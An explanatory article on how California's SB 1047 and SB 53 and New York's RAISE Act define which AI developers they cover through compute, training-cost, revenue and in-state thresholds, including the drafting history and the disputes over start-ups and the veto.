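# Which AI developers US state frontier laws cover: revenue, compute and in-state triggers

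## How a law decides which AI developers it covers

California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a law on frontier AI, the common name for the most powerful general-purpose AI models. The laws mainly require disclosure. Developers must publish how they manage the risk of a catastrophe and report serious safety incidents to the state, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. Only a handful of companies must meet all of these requirements. Each law sets triggers, the conditions that determine whether it covers a developer or model. A company that falls just short of a trigger may have far fewer duties than its closest rival, or none.

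State Senator Scott Wiener introduced California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, Senate Bill 1047, in February 2024. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. In 2025 Wiener introduced SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. It left out several of SB 1047's most disputed requirements, including a shutdown switch and yearly outside audits, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026.

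New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19, 2025, after negotiating a chapter amendment, a follow-up bill used in New York to change a law that the governor has agreed to sign. She signed the amendment on March 27, 2026. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

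### Compute, money and a link to the state

After the veto, Newsom turned to a working group of experts, which produced *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Much of the report's advice on scope concerns thresholds, which it defines as simple rules that compare a measured quantity with a fixed value and place more obligations on whoever exceeds it. Thresholds are common in American law. For example, a business with under $500,000 in annual gross revenue can be exempt from federal record-keeping duties on wages and hours, and a bank with $250 billion in assets faces closer supervision from the Federal Reserve. Any threshold is a compromise, because it adds obligations at a single point while most risks increase gradually.

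A law on AI could decide which developers it covers by their staff or revenue, the resources used to build a model (such as computing power), the model's performance on a test, or the number of people who use it. Test results exist only after training, and user numbers only after release, which is too late for a rule on, for example, the handling of training data. Developers know their revenue and budget for computing power before training starts, so these two measures, which California and New York chose, can be applied earlier.

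Under a June 2026 executive order, federal agencies instead identify "covered frontier models" through a classified benchmarking process in which the National Security Agency has the final say, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026). Because the process is classified, a developer can hardly predict whether its models will be covered.

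California and New York both start with training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and set the threshold at more than 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). Compute stands in for risk, which is harder to measure. Heim and Koessler (2024) argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* that more compute tends to lower a model's prediction error, lower error tends to go with greater ability, and greater ability tends to bring greater risk, through misuse or because more people come to depend on the model. None of these correlations is perfect, so they call compute a very crude proxy for risk.

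They still defend using compute because it is easy to calculate, developers can estimate it before training, and cloud providers can check it without seeing trade secrets. It is also hard to game, since cutting compute generally means accepting a weaker model. They conclude that compute should serve as a first filter to pick out models for closer scrutiny, and that the choice of safety measures should rest on better evidence. The California group likewise advised against using compute alone. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) adds that compute should never determine whether a risky activity may go ahead. SB 53 and the RAISE Act are mostly consistent with that advice, since crossing the compute threshold triggers duties to disclose and report but does not ban release.

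SB 1047 set a threshold of $100 million on the cost of the training run, while SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act use the developer's revenue. Under the latter two, a developer over the compute threshold takes on the heaviest duties if it and its affiliates (companies under common control with it) had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. Revenue is a proxy for the capacity to bear regulation. In SB 53's opening findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the legislature wrote of "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier." Once a developer has closed its books for one year, it knows whether it will meet the revenue test for the next.

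The California group distrusted measures of company size because they can miss a small organization that builds a hugely influential model, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did, and can cover a large company from another industry that is only experimenting with AI. SB 53 solves the second problem by applying its revenue test only to developers already over the compute threshold, but a small company with a powerful model still escapes the heavier duties. A Carnegie Endowment paper (2025) nevertheless argues that lawmakers should regulate the large businesses that build models, as they already do in insurance and finance, because rules that single out models by their technical features may quickly go out of date.

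New York's RAISE Act also requires a link to the state, or in-state nexus. Under section 1425 of the amended text in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the act covers only frontier models that are developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. SB 53's definitions contain no such condition, although the US Constitution limits how far any state's law can reach. An in-state nexus reflects the state's own stake in a model, rather than the model's danger or the developer's wealth. A developer knows from the start where its offices and data centers are, but where its model operates depends on other people and may become clear only after release.

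Developers largely decide for themselves whether they fall into these categories. The California group points to an earlier AI policy in New York that let companies alone decide whether they were in scope, which resulted in "widespread null compliance." SB 53 directs California's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year and to consider, among other things, whether developers can tell before training if the law will cover them and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

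### Counting the operations

A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one addition or multiplication of numbers in the format that computers use for fractions and very large values. A total in FLOP measures work done, while the FLOP per second that chip makers advertise is a speed. Heim and Koessler give the example of an Nvidia A100, an older AI chip with a top speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second. In a week at full speed, it performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations. Reaching 10^26 operations in a week would take more than 500,000 of these chips running at full speed.

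For the language models now in common use, a rule of thumb gives the total without any knowledge of the hardware:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers that make up a model. Tokens are the words and word fragments into which developers split the training text. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to correct the parameter afterward takes about four more.

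Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens of text would take an estimated 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP, or 96 percent of the threshold. Another 1.7 trillion tokens would put it over the threshold.

That calculation assumes a dense model, in which every parameter helps process every token. Many recent models instead use a mixture-of-experts design, in which part of the model is divided into separate blocks, or "experts," and each token passes through only a few of them. For these models, the formula counts only the active parameters, those used for any one token. Suppose a model has 1 trillion parameters, activates 50 billion per token, and trains on the same 40 trillion tokens. The correct estimate is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, about an eighth of the threshold, whereas using the total parameters would give 2.4 × 10^26, well over it. A model's advertised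 size can therefore be a poor guide to whether it meets the compute trigger.

The formula also omits failed runs, preliminary experiments and the extra arithmetic needed to relate distant parts of a long document to each other, which grows with the length of the text. It covers only pre-training, the long first phase on a broad body of text. Developers then fine-tune the model on selected examples and improve it by reinforcement learning, in which the model practices tasks and is rewarded when it succeeds.

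Both state laws count the compute used in that later work. Heim and Koessler had advised regulators to leave it out. They argued that the amount was small, that developers repeat the work many times for one model, and that the research linking compute to ability concerned pre-training. They estimated that fine-tuning usually takes around 1 percent as much compute as pre-training, and about 14 percent in the largest case they knew of among big models. Adding 1 percent for the 400-billion-parameter model above brings its total to 9.7 × 10^25, which is under the threshold, while adding 14 percent brings it to 1.09 × 10^26, which is over. Those estimates date from 2024, and reinforcement learning has since taken up a growing share of many developers' compute.

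When Heim and Koessler wrote, there was no standard method for measuring training compute. They thought the details weren't critical because the compute used in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year, far more than any difference between methods. The choice of method matters little for a developer far above or below the threshold, but it can decide whether a law covers a developer at 96 percent of it.

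In the blog post *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (2024), Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, estimated the cost of a training run that uses 10^26 operations. He assumed that Nvidia's H100 chip runs at 40 percent of its top speed, or 2.88 × 10^18 operations an hour, so the run would take about 34.7 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour that is $69 million, and Clark added half again for bugs and breakdowns to reach $104 million. In early 2024, then, a $100 million cost test and a 10^26 compute test covered roughly the same training runs. The two tests diverge as computation gets cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys on AI chips doubles every 2.1 years, and at that pace Clark's run would have cost about half as much by the middle of 2026.

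### Where 10^26 came from

The figure goes back to Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) calls the order the "first living example" of a compute threshold. Companies training a model with more than 10^26 operations had to notify the federal government, describe how they protected the model from theft, and report the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behavior. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23 operations.

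The order used the larger number, 10^26 operations, again in a passage on foreign customers who rent American cloud computers (Federal Register, 2023). That passage applied only if the training also took place on a cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second. At its theoretical maximum, such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in under twelve days.

The order's general threshold of 10^26 operations marked the next generation of models; no one had measured a danger that begins at that level. Heim and Koessler placed the leading models of mid-2024 between 10^25 and 10^26, and as of July 2024 no developer had officially reported a model above the threshold. State bills had already adopted the figure by the time President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. SB 53 and the RAISE Act also repeat the order's wording, "integer or floating-point operations," and CSIS's *Toward a Federal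 Framework* finds that the order's threshold remains the reference point for most of the state bills.

The European Union's AI Act sets a compute threshold ten times lower, presuming that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Developers can rebut that presumption with evidence, and regulators can designate a model that falls below the threshold. The American state thresholds, by contrast, are fixed until a legislature changes them.

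A fixed compute threshold becomes outdated, though it is not obvious whether to raise or lower it. New designs get more ability out of each operation, and *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) warns that this could make such thresholds obsolete. That is a reason to lower them. But cheaper chips bring smaller organizations over the same threshold, and experience may show that the models just above it are fairly safe. Heim and Koessler count both as reasons to raise it.

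### Open weights and distillation

Developers release models in different ways. OpenAI offered GPT-4 through an API, which lets other people's software send requests to a model that stays on the company's machines. Meta released Llama 3.3 as an open-weight model, publishing its trained parameters, or weights, so that anyone could download them, run the model on their own hardware and alter it. The 2023 executive order recognized that publishing weights has substantial benefits for innovation but also creates security risks, since users who have the weights can remove the model's built-in safeguards.

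Publishing a model's weights does not change the compute used to develop it or the developer's revenue for the previous year. Publishing does count as deployment in both states, because their definitions of "deploy" include making a model available for copying or modification. The California group observes that developers of open models may lack information about downstream use. Without that information, a developer may not know whether anyone is running the model in New York.

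In distillation, a developer has a strong model, often called the teacher, answer many prompts and then trains a smaller student model on the answers. The student can pick up much of the teacher's skill with a small fraction of the compute. By the usual formula, training a 30-billion-parameter student on 1 trillion tokens of the teacher's output uses about 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP, less than 0.2 percent of the threshold, regardless of how much compute went into training the teacher.

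Distillation, which trains a "student" model on the answers of a "teacher" model, weakens the link between compute and ability on which the trigger depends. LawAI, a legal research institute, lists distillation, more efficient training and the growing use of compute when a model answers questions among the developments that may make models below a threshold worth covering. The California group notes that distillation requires complex accounting. SB 53's definition counts the original training run and the developer's later modifications, but does not mention compute that someone else used for a teacher. The student's developer does not need the teacher's weights, only access to its answers through an API.

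## SB 1047's changing definition of a covered model, 2024

The first drafts of SB 1047 could have covered a distilled model however little compute its developer used, because a model could qualify on ability alone. Senator Wiener dropped the ability test in June 2024, and the bill's scope changed twice more before the legislature passed it. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists twelve versions, from the bill introduced on February 7 to the enrolled text of September 3, which went to the governor.

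Every version of SB 1047 applied to a "covered model." With some exceptions, the developer of a covered model had to adopt a written safety protocol, be able to shut the model down, and test whether it could help cause extreme harm, such as mass casualties or a cyberattack doing $500 million in damage. The developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

### Compute or similar capability, February to May

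As introduced, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations "in 2024." It also covered a model that "could reasonably be expected to have similar performance" on common benchmarks, the tests developers use to compare models. A model that fell short on a particular benchmark still counted if it was "of otherwise similar general capability."

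The February text covered a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the compute figure, if it was as good as one trained with 10^26. But the duties began before training, when it was difficult for a developer to know how good the model would be. The comparison was also difficult because the most advanced models of mid-2024 had used roughly a tenth of the threshold compute, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), so no one outside the labs could say how a 10^26 model performed.

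The words "in 2024" in the compute test caused a separate problem, because they could be read to exclude a model trained with the same compute in 2025. According to a footnote in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), which analyzes the March 20 version, the words had been left in by mistake and Wiener had agreed to remove them.

The April 16 version of SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), covered every model trained with more than 10^26 operations, regardless of the year. Its capability test also covered any model whose training compute was "sufficiently large that it could reasonably be expected to have similar or greater performance" compared with a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024.

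That wording fixed the capability bar at the 2024 level. As training methods improved, developers would need less compute to reach it, so the law would cover smaller and smaller training runs. If the compute needed halved each year, for example, the effective threshold would fall to 5 × 10^25 operations after one year and 2.5 × 10^25 after two. However, the April text made distilled models harder to classify, because it replaced February's test of expected performance alone with a test of whether the amount of compute was large enough to explain that performance. The developer of a distilled model could have argued that no one would have expected such performance from the compute alone.

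Neither the February nor the April text had a test of company size or spending, so a start-up with a qualifying model had the same duties as Google. Under the February text, a developer could avoid these duties by making a "positive safety determination," which meant certifying under penalty of perjury that its model had no hazardous capability. One permitted ground was that the model would score lower on every relevant benchmark than another model already known to be safe. The April text renamed this the "limited duty exemption" and made it optional. The exemption suited companies whose models were less capable than the leading ones, if an executive was willing to sign the certification.

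Both texts classed a modified copy of a model as a "derivative model" and left most duties with the developer of the original, however much someone else had retrained the copy. Fine-tuners of other companies' models therefore had few obligations, while companies that released open weights could remain responsible for models that others had substantially rebuilt.

### The $100 million condition, June

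The Senate passed the bill on May 21. Wiener then amended it to address industry groups' concerns, according to MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*. At a town hall covered in Transformer's *Wiener*, he said the bill was aimed only at the "absolute largest models" and that he would change it to make this clearer.

The June 5 version removed the similar-capability test and added a cost threshold. A model was now covered only if it had used more than 10^26 operations and "the cost of that quantity of computing power would exceed" $100 million. Developers had to calculate the cost from "average market prices of cloud compute," so a company that owned its chips or had negotiated a discount couldn't use its own lower costs. The version current in July, which Orrick (2024) quotes, used prices from the start of training. Developers still made the assessment themselves, but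 they could therefore settle the question before training began.

The bill no longer covered the cheap but capable model or the distilled one. The change from "or" to "and" also reversed how the bill's coverage would shift over time. Progress in training methods would have widened coverage under the April text, whereas falling prices would narrow it under the June text, because a training run of 10^26 operations would fall outside the bill once it cost less than $100 million.

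The dollar condition may already have been harder to meet than the compute condition when Wiener made the change. At Jack Clark's early-2024 price of $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10^26 operations cost $69 million before any allowance for bugs and breakdowns, and $100 million bought about 1.44 × 10^26 operations. At $3 an hour, the same run cost $104 million. Which condition was harder to meet therefore depended on the market price a developer argued for.

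The June 5 version also limited the original developer's responsibility for other people's fine-tuning. If someone retrained a model with more than 25 percent of the compute used to train the original, the result no longer counted as a derivative. To apply the rule, a fine-tuner had to know how much compute the original developer had used, and the draft required that developer to supply the figure.

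The Assembly privacy committee replaced this percentage with a fixed number when it took up the bill on June 18. From the June 20 version onward, a model "created by fine-tuning a covered model" was also covered if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations. Whoever did that fine-tuning became its developer and took over the duties. The two thresholds were equal for an original model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations. For larger models, the fixed number made the fine-tuner responsible after less compute than the percentage did.

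The committee had doubts about its own figure. Leaked specifications suggested that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens. The company said that a model's behavior begins to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, which is about one 65-millionth of that training data. The original developer would remain responsible for models fine-tuned with anything from that amount up to nearly a third of the compute used to train a threshold-sized model, and the committee wasn't sure that any developer could guarantee safety across that range.

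Three of the committee's other changes affected scope. It abolished the limited duty exemption, which the California Chamber of Commerce had called a "perpetual catch-22" because developers had to judge a model before training it. It rewrote the definition of a developer, which had excluded computing clusters and so might have let OpenAI escape the bill by buying one. It also closed a gap that would have let a company copy its own model onto different hardware, call the copy a derivative and avoid most of the bill.

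### What a state agency could change from 2027

The committee expected the compute figures to become outdated, but it didn't know whether models trained with 10^25 operations would become dangerous or models trained with 10^26 would turn out to be harmless. Its amendments required a new Frontier Model Division to issue regulations updating both compute thresholds by January 1, 2027, and every year after that. The original numbers would stay in force until the division did so.

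Only the legislature, not the division, could change the $100 million cost threshold, apart from a yearly adjustment for inflation starting in 2026. The committee presented this as a safeguard for smaller companies. It also meant that the division could raise the compute threshold with full effect, but lowering it would have brought few more models under the law. Suppose the division had concluded in 2027 that 10^25 operations were enough for a dangerous model and lowered the threshold to that level. On Clark's figures, such a run costs about $7 million, so the cost threshold would still have excluded nearly all the models the change was meant to cover.

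### The $10 million floor for fine-tuning, August

Wiener announced the last major set of amendments on August 15. They removed the Frontier Model Division and gave its power over the compute thresholds to the existing Government Operations Agency, under a nine-member board. They also added a minimum cost for fine-tuning. In the enrolled text, reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, a fine-tuned model counted as a covered model only if the fine-tuning compute reached 3 × 10^25 operations and its cost, "as reasonably assessed by the developer, exceeds ten million dollars."

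The $10 million floor made no immediate difference, because 3 × 10^25 operations cost about $21 million at $2 per chip-hour. But Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, called the floor permanent: "No government agency is able to change this threshold." If the agency had cut the compute figure for fine-tuning to 10^24 operations, for example, anyone spending less than $10 million would still have had no obligations. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* adds that a person had to use the whole threshold amount themselves, so someone who downloaded an open model did not have to count earlier users' fine-tuning, which they often couldn't know about.

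The drafters seem to have made a mistake when they added the floor. They put the same $10 million condition into the definition of a "covered model derivative," meaning the altered copies for which the original developer stayed responsible. Read literally, that part of the definition excluded a copy fine-tuned for $50,000, even though cheap fine-tuning is by far the most common kind. Calvin's overview describes the floor only as protection for fine-tuners and doesn't mention relief for the original developer.

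The table applies the main versions to three kinds of developer.

| Version | Cheap but capable model | Start-up | Fine-tuner |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 7 and April 16 | Covered if expected to match a 10^26 model; less certain for distilled models from April | Same test as a large company, with an exemption for models shown to be safe | Most duties stay with the original developer |
| June 5 | Not covered | Covered only above 10^26 operations and $100 million for one model | Result stops being a derivative above 25 percent of the original compute |
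| June 20 and July 3 | Not covered | As on June 5, but without the exemption | Covered from 3 × 10^25 operations |
| Enrolled text, September 3 | Not covered | As on June 20 | Covered from 3 × 10^25 operations if the cost is over $10 million |

Every version of the definition would have applied the same tests to foreign and American labs, because none mentioned where a developer was based. In practice, the June amendments mattered most to foreign labs that built strong models on small budgets, because the later drafts no longer covered such models, as the early ones had on paper.

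### Why the bill had no revenue test

Nothing in SB 1047 depended on a company's revenue. A laboratory with no sales could be covered if it spent $120 million on computing power for one model, while a large corporation that spent $60 million would not be.

The bill's supporters saw the model itself as the source of danger. The privacy committee wrote that the bill rested on the idea that advanced models are "inherently risky above a certain compute threshold" and that it made little sense to exempt some of them entirely. A revenue test would have exempted a young company that had investors' money but no customers yet. The main duties also began before training, when the model had not yet produced any revenue.

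The $100 million figure spared small companies, as a revenue test might otherwise have done. Wiener wrote that the amendment was meant to avoid "unintentionally sweeping in startups." The bill also based penalties on training cost. Under the final text, a first serious violation could bring a penalty of up to 10 percent of the market price of the computing power used to train the model, and later ones up to 30 percent.

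Because coverage depended on the model, a company could not avoid it by moving revenue to a sister company. Under the bill, a court could hold affiliated companies jointly liable if they had structured themselves to unreasonably avoid liability and that structure would frustrate the recovery of penalties. This clause affected who paid for a violation but did not extend coverage to any additional model.

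### The dispute over start-ups

Y Combinator, which funds and trains start-ups, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) campaigned against the bill. Wiener answered both on July 1, 2024, in an open letter titled *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*. He repeated several times that the bill did not cover start-ups, since it applied only to models costing over $100 million to train (Wiener, 2024).

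Andreessen Horowitz (2024) replied on August 2, two weeks before the final amendments. The firm's chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy, argued that the $100 million threshold was "largely meaningless" because even early-stage AI companies routinely had training costs above it. He said that many start-ups, including some in the firm's own portfolio, had raised well over $100 million to pay for training. But money raised is a poor measure of coverage, because the bill counted the computing cost of a single model, while a start-up's funds also pay for salaries, data, failed experiments and several generations of models. Even so, the letter showed that Wiener had overstated his case. His statement was a prediction about what start-ups could afford, and the bill contained no exemption for a start-up that spent enough on a single model to be covered.

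The firm's argument about fine-tuning was weaker. It said the July text covered fine-tuned models "regardless of training costs," which was literally true because the $10 million floor did not yet exist. But reaching the threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations would have cost about $21 million at Clark's price. The firm also said in its letter that at least three existing models exceeded this threshold, naming Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Llama 3.1-405B and, probably, GPT-4. Those figures are for each model's original training, but the threshold applied to additional training of a model that was already covered. None of the three was covered, because none had used 10^26 operations.

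From June 20, the bill defined a developer as someone who had trained a covered model from scratch or fine-tuned one above the threshold. Another claim, that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law, mistakenly treated everyone who made a derivative as a developer. It relied on the definition of a derivative, which set no minimum for changes other than fine-tuning. A start-up that connected an open model to its own software produced a derivative but had none of a developer's duties. Businesses that relied on a model might still lose access to it if the original developer had to withdraw it.

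The compute used to train leading models was growing 4.1-fold a year, and Andreessen Horowitz's letter also predicted that the number of covered models would at least triple within a year. It compared the bill to the export controls of the 1990s, whose limits on "supercomputers" would now apply to smartphones. The comparison fits a threshold based on compute alone but not the combined test of compute and cost, because a training run that had become cheap would have fallen below $100 million.

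The argument is stronger when it is about budgets. If compute grows 4.1-fold a year while the price of computation halves every 2.1 years, spending on each leading model still roughly triples annually, so a start-up trying to keep up with the leaders would soon have reached $100 million. Whether that counts against the bill depends on whether such a company is still a start-up. Wiener's supporters considered it a large laboratory that could afford safety tests. To the firm, it was a young business that spent nearly everything on computing and had to hire outside lawyers, while its established rivals already had legal departments.

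The firm also objected that the agency would have unlimited discretion to change the thresholds. But the bill barred the agency from ever lowering the $100 million threshold, and required it to consider the compute used in models found likely to cause harm, comparable federal thresholds, and comments from academics, industry and open-source developers.

Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, made a different complaint about competition. It argued that lighter treatment of derivative models would encourage companies to build on the largest existing models instead of training their own, which would entrench the incumbents. This objection would apply even if the bill imposed no direct duties on start-ups.

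### "Doing business in California"

Y Combinator had warned that AI development would leave California because companies elsewhere would be free of the bill's burdens. In his July letter, Wiener answered that the bill applied to "any developer doing business in California, regardless of where they're located." He compared it to California's data privacy laws and said that a laboratory could escape it only by giving up business in the world's fifth-largest economy. When OpenAI suggested in August that companies would leave, he called this a "tired argument" and again said that the bill would apply to businesses offering services to Californians, as Fortune (2024) reported.

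The version of SB 1047 introduced in February contains no condition about doing business in California, and neither do the definitions, duties and penalties of the enrolled text. Both versions define a "person" to include any corporation, regardless of where it is incorporated or operates, and a developer is a person with a certain relationship to a model. By contrast, the California Consumer Privacy Act includes doing business in the state in its definition of a covered business.

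In its reply, Andreessen Horowitz wrote that the bill lacked "any nexus between its requirements and the state of California" and applied to developers whether or not they dealt with Californians. The firm concluded that the bill burdened interstate commerce so heavily that it would violate the US Constitution. It also argued that, because courts presume that a state's laws stop at its borders, the bill would not govern developers elsewhere, so developers could avoid it by leaving California.

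Wiener was wrong about the bill's wording, but he may have been right about which companies it would cover. The text did not limit the bill to companies based in California either, so it supported Y Combinator's reading no better than his. A court would have had to supply a limit within the bounds the Constitution sets for state laws, and an obvious one is whether a company does business in California.

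The answer might also have varied by duty. The final text barred a developer from making a dangerous model available for commercial or public use, and a foreign company that sold access to Californians would have done that at least partly in the state. The text also required a safety protocol before training started. California had a much weaker connection to that stage if the company trained its model in Texas or Beijing and had not yet offered it to anyone. A clause on doing business in the state would have settled much of this in advance, but none of the bill's twelve versions included one.

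### Outsiders renting Californian computers

The bill could also reach distant developers through the companies that rent out computing power. From February to September, it placed duties on anyone operating a "computing cluster," defined as a group of machines joined by connections of over 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second.

The duties applied when a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model. Under the enrolled text in AGORA, the operator had to identify the customer, the business purpose and the means of payment, including the account number or cryptocurrency wallet. It also had to assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model. This improved on the February draft, which had asked about plans to "deploy" one. The operator had to log the IP addresses the customer connected from, keep records for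 seven years, give them to the attorney general on request and be able to shut down the customer's computing resources promptly.

California might have struggled to enforce a safety protocol against a Singapore laboratory that rented a cluster in the state to train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations but had no office, staff or customers there. It could more easily have enforced the law against the data center's owner, who faced penalties of up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for each later one, with a limit of $10 million for related violations. The owner could have told the attorney general who was training the model, and would have had the means to stop the run. The passage on foreign customers of American cloud companies in President Biden's 2023 executive order had a similar aim.

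Renting a cluster did not in itself create any duty for the customer, and the identity checks were easy to avoid. A laboratory could divide its training among several operators, so that none of them supplied enough computing power for a covered model, or use a cluster below the minimum capacity in the definition. A cluster capable of 5 × 10^19 operations per second, half that minimum, would complete 10^26 operations in about 58 days at 40 percent of top speed, and its owner would have had no duties under this section. The provisions did not apply at all to a laboratory with its own chips abroad. After June, the checks applied only to customers using enough computing power to train a model above the $100 million figure, so cheaper training runs were exempt here too.

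The section on computing clusters did not mention California either. Read literally, it applied to the owner of any large cluster in the world. It applied most naturally to clusters inside the state, whose physical connection to California was hard to dispute.

### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, over concerns about which models it covered, according to Foley & Lardner (2024). He argued in his veto message that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialized models might prove equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, a complaint the California Chamber of Commerce had made in June.

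The sponsors replied the same day but did not address the point about small models. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, published by his office, Senator Scott Wiener said the governor had complained in his veto message both that the bill "doesn't go far enough" and that it "goes too far." Wiener rejected any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis, since leading AI researchers had helped write it, and regretted that the governor had not offered his criticisms while there was time to act on them. His main argument was that, without the bill, the companies building the most powerful models were bound only by their own voluntary commitments. Calvin called the veto a gamble with public safety.

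That is a fair answer to the governor's objection that the bill covered too little, because a law on large models would not have prevented a second law on small ones. But it doesn't show that size was the right test. Wiener came closer to showing that in July, when he wrote that developers had tested the models then on the market, all of them below 10^26 operations, for highly hazardous abilities. On the evidence available that summer, the threshold excluded models known to be incapable of critical harm, and the state agency could revise it if the evidence changed.

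The weakness in that defense was the $100 million condition. If an agency had found a dangerous model that cost $7 million to train, it could have lowered the compute threshold and the bill still would not have covered the model. One protection did extend to small models. Employees of a covered developer could report an unreasonable risk from any AI model, covered or not, without retaliation. The bill did not extend this protection to employees of companies that built only small models.

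The February draft would have met part of Newsom's objection, since it covered models that had broad abilities but cost little to train. Wiener dropped that coverage to reassure start-ups. The draft would probably still have missed the specialized models Newsom had in mind, because it compared models by general performance, and a system that only designs proteins would score badly on general tests. SB 1047 took its 10^26 threshold from Biden's executive order but left out the order's lower threshold for models trained on biological sequences.

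## SB 53 adds a revenue test to the compute test, 2025

The working group that Newsom convened after the veto published its final report in June 2025. The Senate had already voted 37–0 in May to pass Wiener's successor bill, SB 53, which then dealt with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. In July Wiener expanded the bill to include safety disclosures based on the working group's advice. The test for which developers it covered then changed twice in two months.

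### The working group's advice on thresholds

The group's main recommendation was that a threshold should match the purpose of the rule. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* suggests using revenue or staff numbers to protect start-ups, and test results to prevent the misuse of a particular ability. For lawmakers worried about large-scale disruption, it suggests looking at how widely people use a model. The European Union's Digital Services Act takes this last approach, placing extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

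The group also considered when a quantity becomes known, how hard it is to measure and whether outsiders can check it. For example, outsiders can repeat a test of a model's abilities, but they may need access to records of the computers used to check its training compute. Because each measure has different weaknesses, the group rejected using a single threshold for all purposes. It urged lawmakers to allow both the measures and the threshold numbers to be changed.

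The group also objected that models handling different kinds of data, such as text and images, need very different amounts of compute, and that the amount used doesn't show how many people will rely on the model. It concluded that lawmakers should use compute thresholds only as an initial filter, if at all.

The group had published a draft in March and received more than 60 responses. Respondents disagreed about compute thresholds. Arnold, Bullock and colleagues, in *LawAI’s Comments on the Draft Report*, called them "an excellent initial filter" and recommended combining them with exemptions and tiers of duties. Others wanted the group to dismiss the thresholds more firmly. The final report criticized relying on compute alone more strongly than the draft had, and SB 53 later adopted a tiered design like the one LawAI had recommended.

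The group considered a revenue threshold appropriate if the aim was to protect start-ups, but said general measures of company size seemed "generally undesirable" for AI. It noted that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, like DeepSeek, could all look small by conventional measures such as staff numbers. Both supporters and opponents of a revenue test were therefore able to cite the report.

### Compute alone, July 8

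Wiener announced the expanded bill on July 9, according to Encode AI (2025), an advocacy group that co-sponsored it. The new text, dated July 8, imposed duties on a "large developer," meaning anyone who had trained, or begun to train, at least one foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model is a general-purpose model trained on broad data. The definition had no revenue or spending test.

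The bill's findings justified relying on compute alone by stating that the threshold "captures only highly resourced developers spending hundreds of millions of dollars," according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis prepared for a July 16 hearing. That was already doubtful for a developer just above the threshold. In early 2024, Jack Clark put the cost of such a training run at $104 million. At the rate computation was getting cheaper, the same run would have cost under $70 million by July 2025. Developers' total spending would be higher because they also pay for staff, data and experiments, but the threshold would become a weaker indicator of a developer's wealth each year.

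The July 8 text also covered more models than the final law. Once one model crossed the threshold, the bill also covered the developer's smaller foundation models, unless the developer's published safety protocol explained why they posed no material catastrophic risk. The California Chamber of Commerce and allied trade groups objected to requiring developers to justify each exclusion.

More broadly, they complained that the bill focused on the developer's size instead of the model's risk. They cited DeepSeek and the working group's warning about small companies with powerful models. They also warned against using the cost of computing power as a fallback, as SB 1047 had done. Chamber of Progress attacked a "$100,000,000 compute cost threshold," although the July 8 definition had no such test. It wanted lawmakers to consider a model's capabilities and uses instead.

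### A $100 million revenue test, July 16

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed adding a revenue test, and Wiener agreed. A developer now counted as large only if it met the compute test and had more than $100 million in annual gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. The committee cited the working group's finding that compute alone was an imperfect basis for deciding whom to regulate, and said a revenue test would spare smaller start-ups undue burdens. It noted that Anthropic had mentioned the same figure in a proposal for transparency rules published on July 7.

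The amendments also removed the finding about highly resourced developers, since the bill now tested their resources directly. They specified that the compute total included later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which the July 8 text had left unclear.

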